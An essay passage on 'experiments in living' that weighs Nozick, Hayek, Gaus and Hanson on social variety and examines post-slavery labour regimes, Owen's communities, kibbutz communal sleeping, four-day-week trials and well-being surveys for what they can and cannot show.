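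In Nozick's framework, anyone may found any sort of community and recruit for it. Communities choose whom to admit, and nobody has to join. A community may be very strict with its members. It can restrict what they read, make them share everything equally, or make giving up their earnings a condition of membership. But it may not impose its way of life on outsiders. A central authority stops communities from seizing one another's people or property, settles the disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that enforcing this right is complicated. A member may want to leave just after the community has paid for her training, and children somehow have to learn what other lives exist, even if their parents would prefer they didn't.

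The filter works only if people leave communities that are bad for them, and Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, gives several reasons why they might stay. Moving may cost too much. Everybody may prefer to start again elsewhere, but only if the others come too. People may wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or they may lack the willpower to go. Bader also notes that in his chapter on utopia, Nozick defines a utopia by its members' wish to remain in it. By that definition, a community could qualify by brainwashing its malcontents, or even by killing them. Nozick's theory of rights forbids this, but he meant the chapter to stand without that theory. A community's survival is evidence of its quality only if its members could have left and would have known if there was somewhere better to go.

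### Competition as discovery

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets. He says it would be absurd to hold a sporting event or offer a prize for a poem if we knew beforehand who would win. Competition is worth having, he argues, only because nobody can predict its results, and it helps partly by disappointing people's expectations. If someone already knew all the relevant facts, competition would be pure waste. Those facts include what people want and how badly they want it, which economists usually take as given.

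Hayek admits that if we do not know what there is to discover, we cannot measure how much of it competition has found. We can only compare societies that use competition with those that do not, and he thinks the history of civilization emphatically favors those that do. Experiments in living have the same problem, since nobody can list the good ways of life that a free society has failed to find.

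The comparison with markets also has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, Hayek thought people in markets make mistakes all the time but suffer for them, learn fast and correct themselves. They drop their failures when they are spending their own money, whereas officials who spend other people's money tend to cover up their failures. A way of life has no price, and the half-year workers don't see a quarterly loss that would alert them to problems with their pensions. The founder of a commune may well be spending her own savings, but her reputation depends on its success, so she, like an official, has reasons to hide bad news.

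*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) raises the more basic objection that if the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, its effect on the common good is ambiguous. Hayek's own premise makes this hard to deny, because nobody can promise good results without being able to foresee them. A society that wants to learn how to live therefore needs a reliable way to drop failures as well as a supply of new ideas.

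### Why distant alternatives are hard to judge

Gaus thinks people can reliably judge in advance which alternatives deserve a trial only when those alternatives are close to the way they already live. That would limit how many trials a planner could skip. The number of alternatives also grows quickly with the number of decisions a society makes. If it makes four kinds of decision, about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to a market, a bureaucracy or a vote, there are 3⁴, or 81, possible societies. With ten kinds of decision there are 59,049.

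In Gaus's example, a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else. A democratic socialist scores this society's justice at 50. Her ideal society, which scores 100, would use votes for everything except private goods. Voting on public goods would be a step towards that ideal. But while the market still sets incomes, the rich may control the votes, and the score could fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes could raise the score to 60, but would make the society less like her ideal. So she must choose between improving her society now and moving it towards her ideal. The 100 is the least reliable of these scores, because nobody has ever lived in a society much like the ideal.

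The difficulty arises because institutions affect one another. Gaus uses a model by Stuart Kauffman in which each of N parts depends on K others. If K is 0, the parts contribute separately, so anyone can improve the whole by improving one part at a time. If K is N − 1, every part depends on every other, and the whole's score after a single change is uncorrelated with its score before.

Gaus is writing about justice, but the parts of a person's life also depend on one another. Suppose full-time work in separate houses scores 50. Half-year work in separate houses scores 40, because rent uses up the savings. Full-time work in a shared house scores 45, because nobody is home long enough to enjoy the company. Half-year work in a shared house scores 70. Someone who starts at 50, changes one thing at a time and keeps only the improvements will stay at 50. To find the 70, somebody has to make both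 changes at once, against the advice of neighbours who have tried one without the other and can truthfully report that it made things worse.

The blog post *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) illustrates Gaus's view with a climber who should probably go to the top of whichever mountain she is on, since she cannot see the highest one from there and probably could not reach it anyway. This is reasonable advice for one climber, but a population can send people up several mountains at once. Gaus describes a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make small improvements to the current product while a few work on something radically different, such as laser discs in the days of the Betamax video recorder. Räikkä (2017) objects to Gaus that people can very often pursue local improvements and more ambitious goals together. This is most plausible when different people do the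 two jobs. Since people understand the alternatives close to their own way of life, a society with ten ways of life can judge many more alternatives than a society with one.

### How lessons travel

A successful trial in one valley helps people in the next only if they hear about it and can act on it. Imitation is the easiest way for a lesson to spread. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blog post written after an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, summarises Joe Henrich's theory that humans owe their success as a species to an innate capacity for copying the people around them, especially those with prestige. Copying works even when nobody knows why a practice is good, but then nobody knows which part to copy. The post speculates that people all over the world wear suits, play golf and keep lawns because, by 1870, other nations had seen Britain winning and copied whatever the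 British did.

Imitators also see some parts of a life much better than others. The half-year workers' neighbours can watch them skating in January but not check their bank balances at seventy. And people often gain prestige through wealth or power, which are weak evidence that their lives are good to live.

Migration should provide better information, because people who move have to live with the result and can describe both places from experience, but it is slow and expensive. Nozick mentions how hard it can be to move and to find out what other communities are like, and he expects some communities to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He concedes that it is harsher to tell someone with friends and roots in a community to leave if they don't like it than to tell an outsider not to join. His remedy is a contract under which a community compensates its members if it changes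 character. Since moving is usually easiest for the young and unattached, migration probably reflects their tastes more than those of parents or the old.

Argument can spread a lesson without anyone moving, if people will listen. Gaus argues that people who see the world very differently from us are the most likely to notice what we have missed, but are also the people we are most likely to dismiss as lunatics. His solution is to pass the lesson along a chain of people whose views are closer together. An evangelical Christian and a radical atheist may each think the other beyond reason, but the evangelical will talk to a Catholic scientist, the Catholic to a broadminded secular scientist, and the secular scientist to the atheist. Part of the lesson may be lost in each conversation. If each of the three passes on 70 percent of what it receives, only about a third of the lesson arrives.

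For this reason Gaus rejects the idea, which he attributes to Nozick, that people who disagree morally should sort themselves into like-minded communities. They would live by their own principles but lose contact with people who could show them their mistakes. Gaus prefers a society of overlapping groups. His example is a professor who demands strict evidence from her students but not from her pastor, and who belongs to a circle of vegetarians but doesn't berate the customers in a sandwich shop. Someone like this can carry ideas between people who would otherwise never meet.

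A way of life can also spread because the group that follows it grows, even if it isn't a good way to live. Imagine two communities in one valley. In the first, couples have two children, who both stay. In the second, couples have six, but half of the children reject the community's way of life and leave as soon as they can. The first community stays the same size, while the second grows by half in each generation, because three children remain for every two parents. After five generations, the second is more than seven times its original size.

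Recruitment can mislead in the same way. If two communities are equally pleasant but members of one spend their evenings recruiting strangers instead of seeing friends, that community will outgrow the other, and by then it may be less pleasant to live in. Gaus cites work in which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that rules that benefit a group can spread very fast under some conditions. This is encouraging, but what benefits a group, such as having many loyal members, may be hard on its members.

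### Why too few people go first

If lessons spread at all, most people do best to let someone else try a new way of life first. Nozick expects many people to stay out of new communities at first and join later, when they can see how things are working out. Suppose a trial leaves the person who makes it 10 units worse off, measured in whatever she values. It has a one-in-ten chance of finding something worth 20 units to her and 1 unit to each of a thousand neighbours who copy it. Her own expected gain is 2, so she has good reason not to try. The expected gain to everyone together is 0.1 × 1,020, or 102, for the same loss of 10. That 102 is what decision theorists call the value of information, meaning the expected gain from the better choices a trial makes possible, before subtracting the loss from making it. In this case 98 percent of it goes to other people.

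A failed trial can also be useful, since others can learn not to repeat it, but the person who made it gets nothing for that. Trials by whole groups are even harder to start, because a founder has to find enough people willing to make the sacrifice at the same time.

Markets have partial remedies for this. An inventor can patent a new gadget, and early buyers at least get to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayek valued early buyers because they pay for the research that later makes the product cheap enough for everyone else. But nobody can patent a way of bringing up children. According to a comment under Schliesser's essay, Hayek also defended inequality on the ground that rich people can afford to try ways of life that nobody could try if wealth were spread more evenly. Perhaps they can, but a life that suits someone with a private income may be a poor guide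 to what would suit a nurse.

Some people do go first. Nozick expects "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints" to found communities, and such people rarely calculate the expected value of doing so. Many are certain they are right, and others find ordinary life unbearable and have little to lose. Everyone else benefits from their overconfidence, but relying on it means that a dull, moderately promising way of life may never find a founder. Bader points out that Nozick's framework allows experiments without requiring any, so if people are too reluctant, a state that does more than Nozick permits might need to offer incentives.

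### Hanson on packages and lost variety

Hanson thinks there is far too little variety in the parts of culture that matter most. His post *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, a response to proposals by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, separates shallow features of a culture, such as food and clothes, from deep ones, such as attitudes to family, fertility, death and war. A person can change her diet by herself, but it is much harder for one couple to raise eight children where flats, cars and jobs are all designed for families with two.

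A new practice introduced alone has to appeal to people who change nothing else about their lives. As part of a package, it can succeed even if nobody would have adopted it alone, just as working half the year was worthwhile only in a shared house. Packages are also harder to learn from. Hanson says that in law or technology people can often see what stayed fixed, and so tell which change produced which result, but that in a culture they mostly can't. He concludes that deep culture has improved mainly by natural selection, in which variants appear and some outlast others. To get more variants, people would have to start many new cults, each trying a whole package for generations and insular enough to keep its children as members.

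Modern societies have become less varied. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these to a single elite culture that spans the world. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die. Norms still change fast through activism and competition for status, but little tests whether the changes work. Hanson calls this cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces his argument to an analogy with biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. He predicts that modern civilization will decline and that descendants of insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the strictly Orthodox Haredim will replace it.

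The prediction is the weakest part. It relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which a shrinking population innovates less, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Jones saying his results "are not a forecast". Hanson grants that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going, though, as the post notes, AI would not cure the drift and might make it worse. The loss of variety is a separate, more plausible claim, though there is no agreed way to count cultures.

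Hanson probably goes too far in saying that deep features can vary only in insulated groups over generations. The students of the 1960s changed their sexual morality within a few years and in full view of everyone else. According to Gaus, many towns, rural areas and much of the American South kept the old rules. Gaus also remembers when a mother could smack her child in a supermarket without anyone finding it remarkable. Hanson could answer that the whole culture changed its attitude to smacking together, which left nothing to compare, as Mill complained about fashion. That answer does not work for sexual morality, because the old and new rules existed side by side.

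A more serious objection is that Hanson judges cultures by how biologically adaptive they are, and adaptive cultures need not be good to live in. The second community in the valley, for example, is highly adaptive. A commune that broke up after twenty years may have given its members the best years of their lives. Hanson holds truth-seeking sacred and, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, expects future cultures to discard it. If he thinks that would be a loss, he is also judging cultures by something other than adaptiveness.

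Survival still matters to an experimenter. A way of life that cannot replace its members, by birth or recruitment, will not remain an option for long, and one that has lasted two centuries has at least avoided some disasters. Its survival is a reason to examine it, but does not show whether the people in it are living well.

Insulation makes that question harder to answer. The contentment of people in an insulated group may reflect adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a narrow set of options. Insulated groups and outsiders also learn little from each other. In Gaus's overlapping groups, lessons spread easily, but constant contact may erode the differences that made those lessons worth learning. The right amount of contact probably varies with the subject. People can keep to a new diet even if their neighbours mock it, while a new way of raising children may need a generation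 without outside interference.

### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen would have thought much of this effort misplaced. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), his attack on Mill, he argued that although good things are various, variety is not good in itself. A nation of sober people, he wrote, would be less varied but happier and better than one in which half the people were habitual drunkards.

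Stephen is right about this, and anyone who values variety as evidence can agree with him. Bader also concedes, on Nozick's behalf, that if everybody really wanted the same kind of community, having several would be a mistake. Hayek saw no point in holding a contest whose winner was already known. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, points out that Mill himself thought people could rightly judge a way of life to be worse even when it harmed nobody else, though he still demanded toleration for it.

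But Stephen's example was habitual drunkenness, and people had already seen enough of it to know that it was bad for them. In the same book he was about as confident that a wife ought to obey her husband, and people have since learned a great deal about that question from couples who lived otherwise. In 1873 he could not have told from his own confidence which of the two questions was settled.

This reply to Stephen justifies variety only while people can still learn from it. Once the results are clear, another trial adds almost nothing, and anyone who wants to protect the person making it must appeal to her freedom or the value of choosing for herself. But results can go out of date, since half-year work might fail while rents are high and succeed after they drop. How much variety a society needs therefore depends on how much people have already learned from other people's lives, and someone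 who thinks past trials have answered most of the important questions will want far fewer new ones.

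## What past experiments in living showed and how their results mislead

Past experiments in living have settled some questions. We know, for example, that a society can manage without slaves. Other experiments showed something narrower than their founders had hoped. Many only seemed to show something, because only the contented members had stayed or because the founder wrote the only account.

### Free labour after slavery

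After slavery ended in Haiti in the 1790s, in Jamaica in the 1830s and in the United States in 1865, somebody in each place had to decide on what terms former slaves would work. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the regimes that followed as experiments in living and asks what people at the time thought they were testing.

Abolitionists agreed that nobody should own another person, but they disagreed about what a freed person was entitled to. Many white abolitionists defined a free worker as someone who sold his labour by contract. By that definition a man could be free even if he owned no land, rented a cabin from his former master and signed yearly contracts to avoid going hungry. Planters doubted that black people would work without the whip. So officials and planters tended to treat free labour as a test of the freed people, which they would pass by continuing to grow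 sugar or cotton for wages. The freed people wanted to know whether the new arrangements amounted to freedom.

In Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the slaves rose in 1791 and French commissioners proclaimed emancipation two years later. The colony's rulers needed exports to pay for an army, so they kept people on the plantations. In 1800 Toussaint Louverture, a general and former slave, put field workers under military discipline. They received a share of the crop but could not leave the estate. This tested whether plantations could outlast slavery, and the workers ended the trial by leaving when they could, to grow food and coffee on small plots in the hills. President Boyer tried to restore plantation labour with a Rural Code in 1826, but his officials could not enforce it in much of the country. Sugar exports had collapsed, so an observer who counted only exports would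 call free labour a failure, even though the workers' choices suggest they had found something they liked better.

Britain's abolition act took effect in Jamaica in August 1834, but it required field workers to serve as "apprentices", working most of the working week for their former masters without pay until 1840. Its defenders called this training for freedom. James Williams, an apprentice of about eighteen, described floggings and the workhouse treadmill in a narrative that British campaigners printed in 1837. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early. Planters then tried to keep their workers by charging rent for the cottages and gardens on their estates. Many families moved out, bought small plots, often with the help of missionaries, and founded free villages. Some still worked on the estates for part of the year, an arrangement close to the half-year life of the town in the earlier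 examples.

Jamaica's sugar output fell too. The workers blamed low wages and high rents, which explains why they left the cane fields but still cleared land, built houses in villages and took produce to market. Planters blamed laziness, which doesn't explain all this other work.

Several states in the American South passed "Black Codes" in 1865. Mississippi's required black workers to have written proof of employment each January. The Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for former slaves, opposed the harshest of these laws but also pressed people to sign yearly contracts. Freed people wanted land, but the government returned most of the land it had confiscated to the former owners. Freed people could still refuse to work in gangs under an overseer, and many held out for plots that a family could farm alone. The result was sharecropping, in which the family paid the landowner with part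 of the crop. It left many families poor and in debt, but they had more control over their working day than gang labourers did.

So in all three places people ended up living under a regime that nobody had designed. Anderson argues that the freed people's resistance also changed how others interpreted the trials. It shaped what whole societies understood by freedom, and it partly corrected white people's racist beliefs about black people. Anderson concludes that in each case the freed people gained more freedom than they would have had under a regime based on the arguments of many white abolitionists, who had worked out what free labour required without drawing on experience.

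Anderson's general claim is that an experiment in living is more likely to correct a systematic moral bias if everyone it affects can help set it up and interpret it. For example, a planter could see that a man had left the estate, but the man knew whether he was giving up work or only getting away from that planter. Testimony alone may not be enough, since people with a bias can ignore it. In a project summary published by ACLS (2013), an American federation of scholarly societies, Anderson also relies on "interpersonal claim-making", in which people press demands on one another. Planters could dismiss what workers said about wages, but they had to take some notice when workers didn't come to cut the cane.

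Anderson compares the actual outcome with regimes that nobody built, so the size of the gain is a matter of judgment. The freed people's power to press their claims also depended on where they lived. Haiti and Jamaica had unoccupied hills, but in Barbados planters owned nearly all the land, and most freed people stayed on the estates. They stayed because land was scarce, so an observer who took their staying as a sign of approval would have been wrong.

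The correction could also be undone. After white Southerners had driven black voters out of politics, the historian William Dunning and his students at Columbia University taught that Reconstruction, the attempt to rebuild the South with black citizens as equals, had failed because black people were unfit to vote. W. E. B. Du Bois disputed this in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), but most white historians kept to the older account for decades afterward. The people who had taken part in the experiment had lost the power to contest its results, and the standard textbooks taught their opponents' conclusion for two generations.

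### When the founder writes the report

Robert Owen, who ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark from 1800, was a kinder experimenter than any planter. He gave the workers better housing and public lectures, and postponed children's factory work so that they could go to school. According to Schliesser, the village made him a great deal of money. Owen announced that the experiment had proved his principles, which he called "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". Schliesser points out that he shared neither his methods nor his data, so his readers had to take his word for the results.

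Owen's father-in-law, David Dale, had tried something similar in the village before him. Owen called Dale's experiment "very partial", by which Schliesser thinks he meant that Dale had not controlled the whole environment. Owen did control it, which made his trial more thorough but harder to learn from. When housing, schooling, working hours and discipline all change together, nobody can tell which of them made the workers more orderly. The village school also taught children Owen's principles from an early age, so their later agreement with him would have been poor evidence. And he was mostly looking for what an employer might want, such as discipline, productivity and less crime, so a spinner might have judged the village differently.

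In 1825, at New Harmony, Indiana, Owen tested the claim that his principles were universal. He bought the site from the Harmony Society, a German religious community that had prospered there for ten years, and invited almost anyone to come. Hundreds came, but they quarrelled, rewrote their constitution several times and gave up communal living in 1827.

Owen blamed the commune's failure on the settlers, whose characters the old society had already formed. Josiah Warren, one of the settlers, blamed the merging of everyone's interests and property, and he went on to found villages on what he called the sovereignty of the individual. Mill says in his *Autobiography* that he borrowed this phrase from Warren's followers for *On Liberty*, the classic defence of experiments in living.

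Warren may have been right, but New Harmony's failure does not prove it. At New Lanark Owen had employees he could dismiss and a profitable mill to pay for the schools, while at New Harmony he had volunteers and very little income. The Harmony Society is a better comparison because its members had lived well from the same fields and in the same buildings, which rules out the site as the cause. But they had shared a faith and a leader for years before they arrived.

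Outside observers, published records and accounts from several kinds of participants all make it harder for a founder to control the story. People who left are especially useful witnesses because they no longer depend on the founder's goodwill, but they may have grievances, and they only know the community as it was when they were in it. Warren and Owen saw the same two years and disagreed about nearly everything. More witnesses might not have settled their disagreement, but would have shown readers in Britain that it existed.

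### Why lasting is a poor measure of living well

The number of years a commune lasted is hard to fake, so it may be a better measure of success than its founders' accounts. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared how long American communes of the nineteenth century lasted and found that religious ones tended to last much longer than secular ones. Sosis and Eric Bressler later counted the sacrifices that communes required of their members, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number of sacrifices made no such difference among secular communes.

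Sosis's explanation is that sacrifices keep out people who would take more from a commune than they give. A lazy man can easily profess a belief, but he will not give up his property and tobacco for it. Sosis suggests that required sacrifices work best when members consider them sacred, because members of a secular commune will ask what each one is for and drop those that seem pointless.

The comparison is good evidence about how groups hold together but much weaker evidence about how their members fared. The Harmony Society left Indiana for Pennsylvania and survived until 1905, a century after its founding, even though it had adopted celibacy in its first years. New Harmony lasted two years, but that alone does not show that life there was worse.

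The sacrifices that help a commune last also make its survival weaker evidence that its members live well. A member who has handed over her savings and stopped speaking to her relatives may stay only because leaving would ruin her. A researcher can partly correct for this by looking at communes that returned a leaver's property, or by asking former members about their lives inside and outside the commune. Neither method covers communes that broke up within a few months and left no records, so a list of known communes probably makes founding one look safer than it was.

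### The children's houses

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, have lasted for more than a century, partly by giving up one of their most distinctive practices, housing children apart from their parents. For decades, children in most kibbutzim ate, played, washed and slept in shared children's houses. Their parents saw them in the afternoon and evening, put them to bed there and went home.

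According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), the kibbutz founders wanted to free women from child care so that they could work and govern alongside men, to turn fathers from authorities into carers, and to raise people suited to communal life. They also wanted to keep children safe. In the early settlements the children had the only brick building while adults lived in tents, and the children never went hungry. Later, kibbutz educators drew on psychoanalysis to argue that sleeping apart from their parents would spare children conflicts with them.

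The kibbutzim had infants sleep away from their parents, which almost no other society had tried. In a sample of 183 societies that Aviezer and colleagues cite, many shared the care of children among several adults, but none had this sleeping arrangement. Without the kibbutzim, researchers would have had to guess at its results.

Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 who spent their days in such houses but slept at home. They used the Strange Situation, a standard procedure in which the mother leaves the room twice for three minutes and observers watch how the infant greets her when she comes back. A securely attached infant is somewhat upset when she leaves and calms down when she returns. The judges did not know which infants slept where. They rated 20 of the infants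 who slept at home (80 percent) as securely attached, compared with 11 of those who slept communally (48 percent).

With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 percentage points. Still, the study's design deals with the problem that made New Lanark so hard to interpret. A kibbutz changed work, property, meals and child care together, and Hanson thinks people can learn little from such packages of traits. But by the time of the study, some kibbutzim had changed the sleeping arrangement and kept the rest. Both groups of infants spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in infants' houses of similar quality. So group care by day does not explain the difference, and it evidently did not prevent four-fifths of the home sleepers from becoming secure.

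Sagi and colleagues think the nights were the cause. Two watchwomen, who changed every week, looked after all the children under twelve, so an infant who had a responsive mother during the day met a near-stranger when it woke crying at night. The researchers do not blame the mothers, because they found no difference between the groups when they filmed mothers and infants playing together. In a later study by Sagi and others, infants' attachment matched their mothers' own, as inferred from interviews, in 76 percent of pairs where the infant slept at home but only 40 percent of pairs where the infant slept communally. This is what one would expect if communal sleeping overrode the mothers' influence.

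Where the children slept was not decided at random, however, and kibbutzim that cared more about children may have changed to home sleeping sooner. The researchers reply that the communal kibbutzim in the sample all voted to change within two years of the study, and that many had waited mainly because they could not afford to enlarge the family homes. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the two groups may have differed in wealth. The researchers matched them on the mothers' age, education, job satisfaction and anxiety, and on the infants' temperament and health, among other things, but matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

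Following the same children through a change avoids some of this. Aviezer and colleagues report a study of one- to six-year-olds who slept badly in the communal houses and better a year later, after they had moved home, although the homes were overcrowded. Because the study compares each child with herself, richer or kinder parents can't explain the improvement. Being a year older might explain it, though the children also came to sleep as well as children raised in families.

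Aviezer and colleagues conclude only that communal sleeping was a problem, and that good group care with several caregivers need not harm a child's relationship with her parents. This is more useful than a verdict on the kibbutz as a whole, since parents in any country can apply it, but it covers only attachment, which is one part of a life. Shapira Berman, a psychoanalyst raised on a kibbutz, remembers days that were "beautiful and rich in experiences" and nights of "almost pure terror". She says she understood some of the effects only after her own analysis. Psychoanalytic theory may have coloured her memories, just as it had once led kibbutz educators to think that sleeping apart from their parents would do children good.

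The trial of sexual equality is harder to interpret. According to Aviezer and colleagues, women remained mainly responsible for children, found their choice of work frustrating, and led the campaign to bring the children home. But hardly any men worked as caregivers, so the kibbutzim never really tried the arrangement that the founders had described. Women looked after other women's children for part of the day and their own in the evening. The campaign may therefore not show that women prefer to be with their children, since a mother who asked for hers back under those conditions may have been choosing the better of two jobs.

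By 1994 only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had children sleep communally, away from their parents. South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents* reports that the last, Baram, voted 134 to 27 to end the practice after pressure from young mothers, one of whom wanted to be at her son's bedside when he cried at night. The kibbutzim governed themselves, so members could stop the experiment once they had reached their own conclusion about it. Children could not vote, but some of the mothers had slept communally as children themselves.

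### People who choose a life and people who are given it

Self-selection, which the kibbutz study had to work around, affects every result in trials of shorter working hours. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Each organisation spent some time cutting out inefficient work and then ran a four-day week for six months at full pay. Employees' stress fell, although Fan told Scientific American, in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, that rushing to get the same work done could have raised it.

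Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling-software company, reports that average hours at participating companies fell from 39.2 to 34.0 a week. That is a drop of about 13 percent, less than the 20 percent that a four-day week suggests. Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10. At 12 companies that had shown interest but not taken part, burnout barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.94.

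An earlier version of the paper didn't include those 12 companies or any other control group, and Nature Human Behaviour rejected it in March 2024, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. One reviewer observed that the workers might have got happier with time anyway. Another pointed out that people surveyed six months apart answer in different seasons, and that employees who want to keep their extra day off have a reason to report that all is well. The journal reconsidered after an appeal, and the published version includes the comparison companies. They control for the season and the passage of time but not for the employees' motive, since only the employees in the trial had a day off to lose.

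The companies had also volunteered, through a group that campaigns for a four-day week. Fan and colleagues think their results probably overestimate the true effect, according to Soon. Managers who volunteer may already trust their staff, and may have more money to cover the lost hours. Self-selection can mislead even when the measured effect is real. Suppose half-year work makes 30 percent of the people in a town better off by 10 points and the other 70 percent worse off by 10. If only the first group tries it and they report honestly, the trial will show an average gain of 10. If the town then puts everybody on half-year work, the average change will be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10, a loss of 4 points.

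Researchers usually address this by drawing lots, for instance to decide which fifty of a hundred applicants start this year. Fan and colleagues considered random assignment impractical for small firms but want a government to sponsor such a trial. Its results would still cover only the kind of company that applies. Few people would let a lottery decide whether they have children or enter a monastery, and few of those would keep to the result for thirty years. So for the longest and most important experiments in living, researchers usually have to compare volunteers with people who seem similar and consider how else the two groups might differ.

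The four-day-week trials also leave it unclear what produced the benefit. Employees whose hours fell more improved more, which suggests that the hours mattered. But companies that cut hours more did no better than those that cut them less. Perhaps the benefit came partly from the reorganisation before the trial, which removed dull meetings as well as reducing working time. A trial that gave some companies the reorganisation without the day off could separate the two effects.

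Reviewers also wondered whether people would get used to the extra day. Soon reports that the gains were still there after twelve months, with slight signs of adaptation only in job satisfaction. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of shorter hours at full pay, covers twelve studies that measured general health and well-being. Seven found significant improvements and none found significant harm, although one reported slightly worse perceived health among blue-collar workers. Almost half of Fan and colleagues' sample worked in professional services, and most had been to college. All of them kept their full pay, so their experience would be of limited help to someone thinking of working half the year for half the money.

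### When people use the same scale differently

Surveys can study ways of life that nobody set up as an experiment. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites, mostly Indigenous and other rural communities that live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. People rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.8, although most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a person a year. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala averaged 8.6 and farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, 5.1.

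These numbers are high compared with those in the Gallup World Poll, the usual source for international comparisons. In 2022, no country with an income per person below $4,500 averaged above 5.5 in that poll, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. If the two surveys are comparable, people have found ways to be about as satisfied as the Swiss or the Danes with a tiny fraction of the money.

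But Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to say which step they are on. Galbraith and colleagues note that a plain question about satisfaction gets higher answers, by 1.0 point on average in the most recent comparison. Subtracting that point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, still above Gallup's 5.5 for poor countries, but the difference between the two questions tends to be larger where incomes are low. A correction of 1.3 would remove the average gap, though the four sites that averaged above 8 would still be above 5.5.

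*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, a 2026 paper using a much larger survey, gives some reason to prefer the plain question. But it is hard to ask that question the same way everywhere. At some of the 19 sites, interviewers explained the question further, let people point to a place on a line, or gave examples of good and bad lives. The four sites where they gave examples averaged 5.8, and the other fifteen averaged 7.1. Galbraith and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only four sites in one group, even a large effect could easily fail to reach significance.

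The spread of answers is also odd in places. Among 174 people in Kumbungu, Ghana, the standard deviation was 0.5 around an average of 5.5, so nearly everybody must have given almost the same answer. In Vavatenina, Madagascar, it was 3.7. Lives in Kumbungu may really be that similar, or people there may think it proper to choose the middle. Galbraith and colleagues found that the village a person lived in explained much more of the variation in satisfaction than household wealth did, and they suggest that social support and trust may be important. But each site had only one research partner, so some of the difference between villages could come from the translations and interviewers.

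Differences in language and manners affect every survey of this kind. *Happy just because*, a study of life satisfaction in three Indigenous societies, warns that people express happiness in ways their culture has taught them, and that researchers may export Western concepts along with their questionnaires. Many participants who said they were satisfied gave no detailed reason.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a larger survey with more questions, covering 202,898 people in 22 countries. Its index averages the answers to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Without the financial questions, Indonesia comes first with 8.47 and Japan last with 5.93. Including them moves Mexico from second to fourth and Brazil from ninth to fifteenth. As with the half-year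 workers' scores, the ranking depends partly on what the researchers count.

For one of the questions on character, people rate how true it is that they always act to promote good in all circumstances. Where people think it rude to praise themselves, a good person will give a low rating. Survey researchers sometimes correct for this by having everyone rate the same short description of an imaginary person's life. If people in one country rate it two points lower than people in another, they can adjust for the difference. The method works only if everyone understands the description in the same way and judges themselves as they judge a stranger.

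Comparing people within a country is often safer, because they are more likely to use the scale in the same way. Using such comparisons, VanderWeele and colleagues found support for Mill's view that different lives suit different people, or at least different places. Married people report higher flourishing than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. In Hong Kong, people who attend religious services more than once a week score 2.33 points higher than people who never go, but in India the difference is only 0.15. These figures don't show how much religion helps people flourish, because healthy people with many friends may find it easier to attend.

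Following the same people for years helps with that, because researchers can see whether the attendance or the flourishing came first. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the second wave, which adds mainland China. About 62 percent of the original participants answered again. In China 90.5 percent did, but in Hong Kong, where religious attendance made the largest difference, only 23.5 percent did. If people whose lives are going badly are more likely to stop answering, the remaining sample will look too happy. The researchers give more weight to people who resemble the dropouts, which corrects for measured differences such as age or education, but not for a divorce that someone went through after the first survey and never reported.

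### Contentment without alternatives

Even if everyone used the rating scale in the same way, adaptive preferences would still be a problem. A villager who rates her life at 8 may have a good life, or she may have learned not to want what she can't get, and the surveys do not distinguish the two. Adaptation affects everyone's ratings, including those of rich people, who get used to comforts and then rate their lives as if they did not have them.

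Slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were content. After emancipation, freed people's refusal to go on working in gangs was strong evidence against this. But many who had professed contentment under slavery had probably been hiding their opinions from people who could flog them. Giving people a way out reveals discontent they have been hiding. It reveals adaptation less reliably, because a person who has really come to want only the life she has may stay in it even when she can leave.

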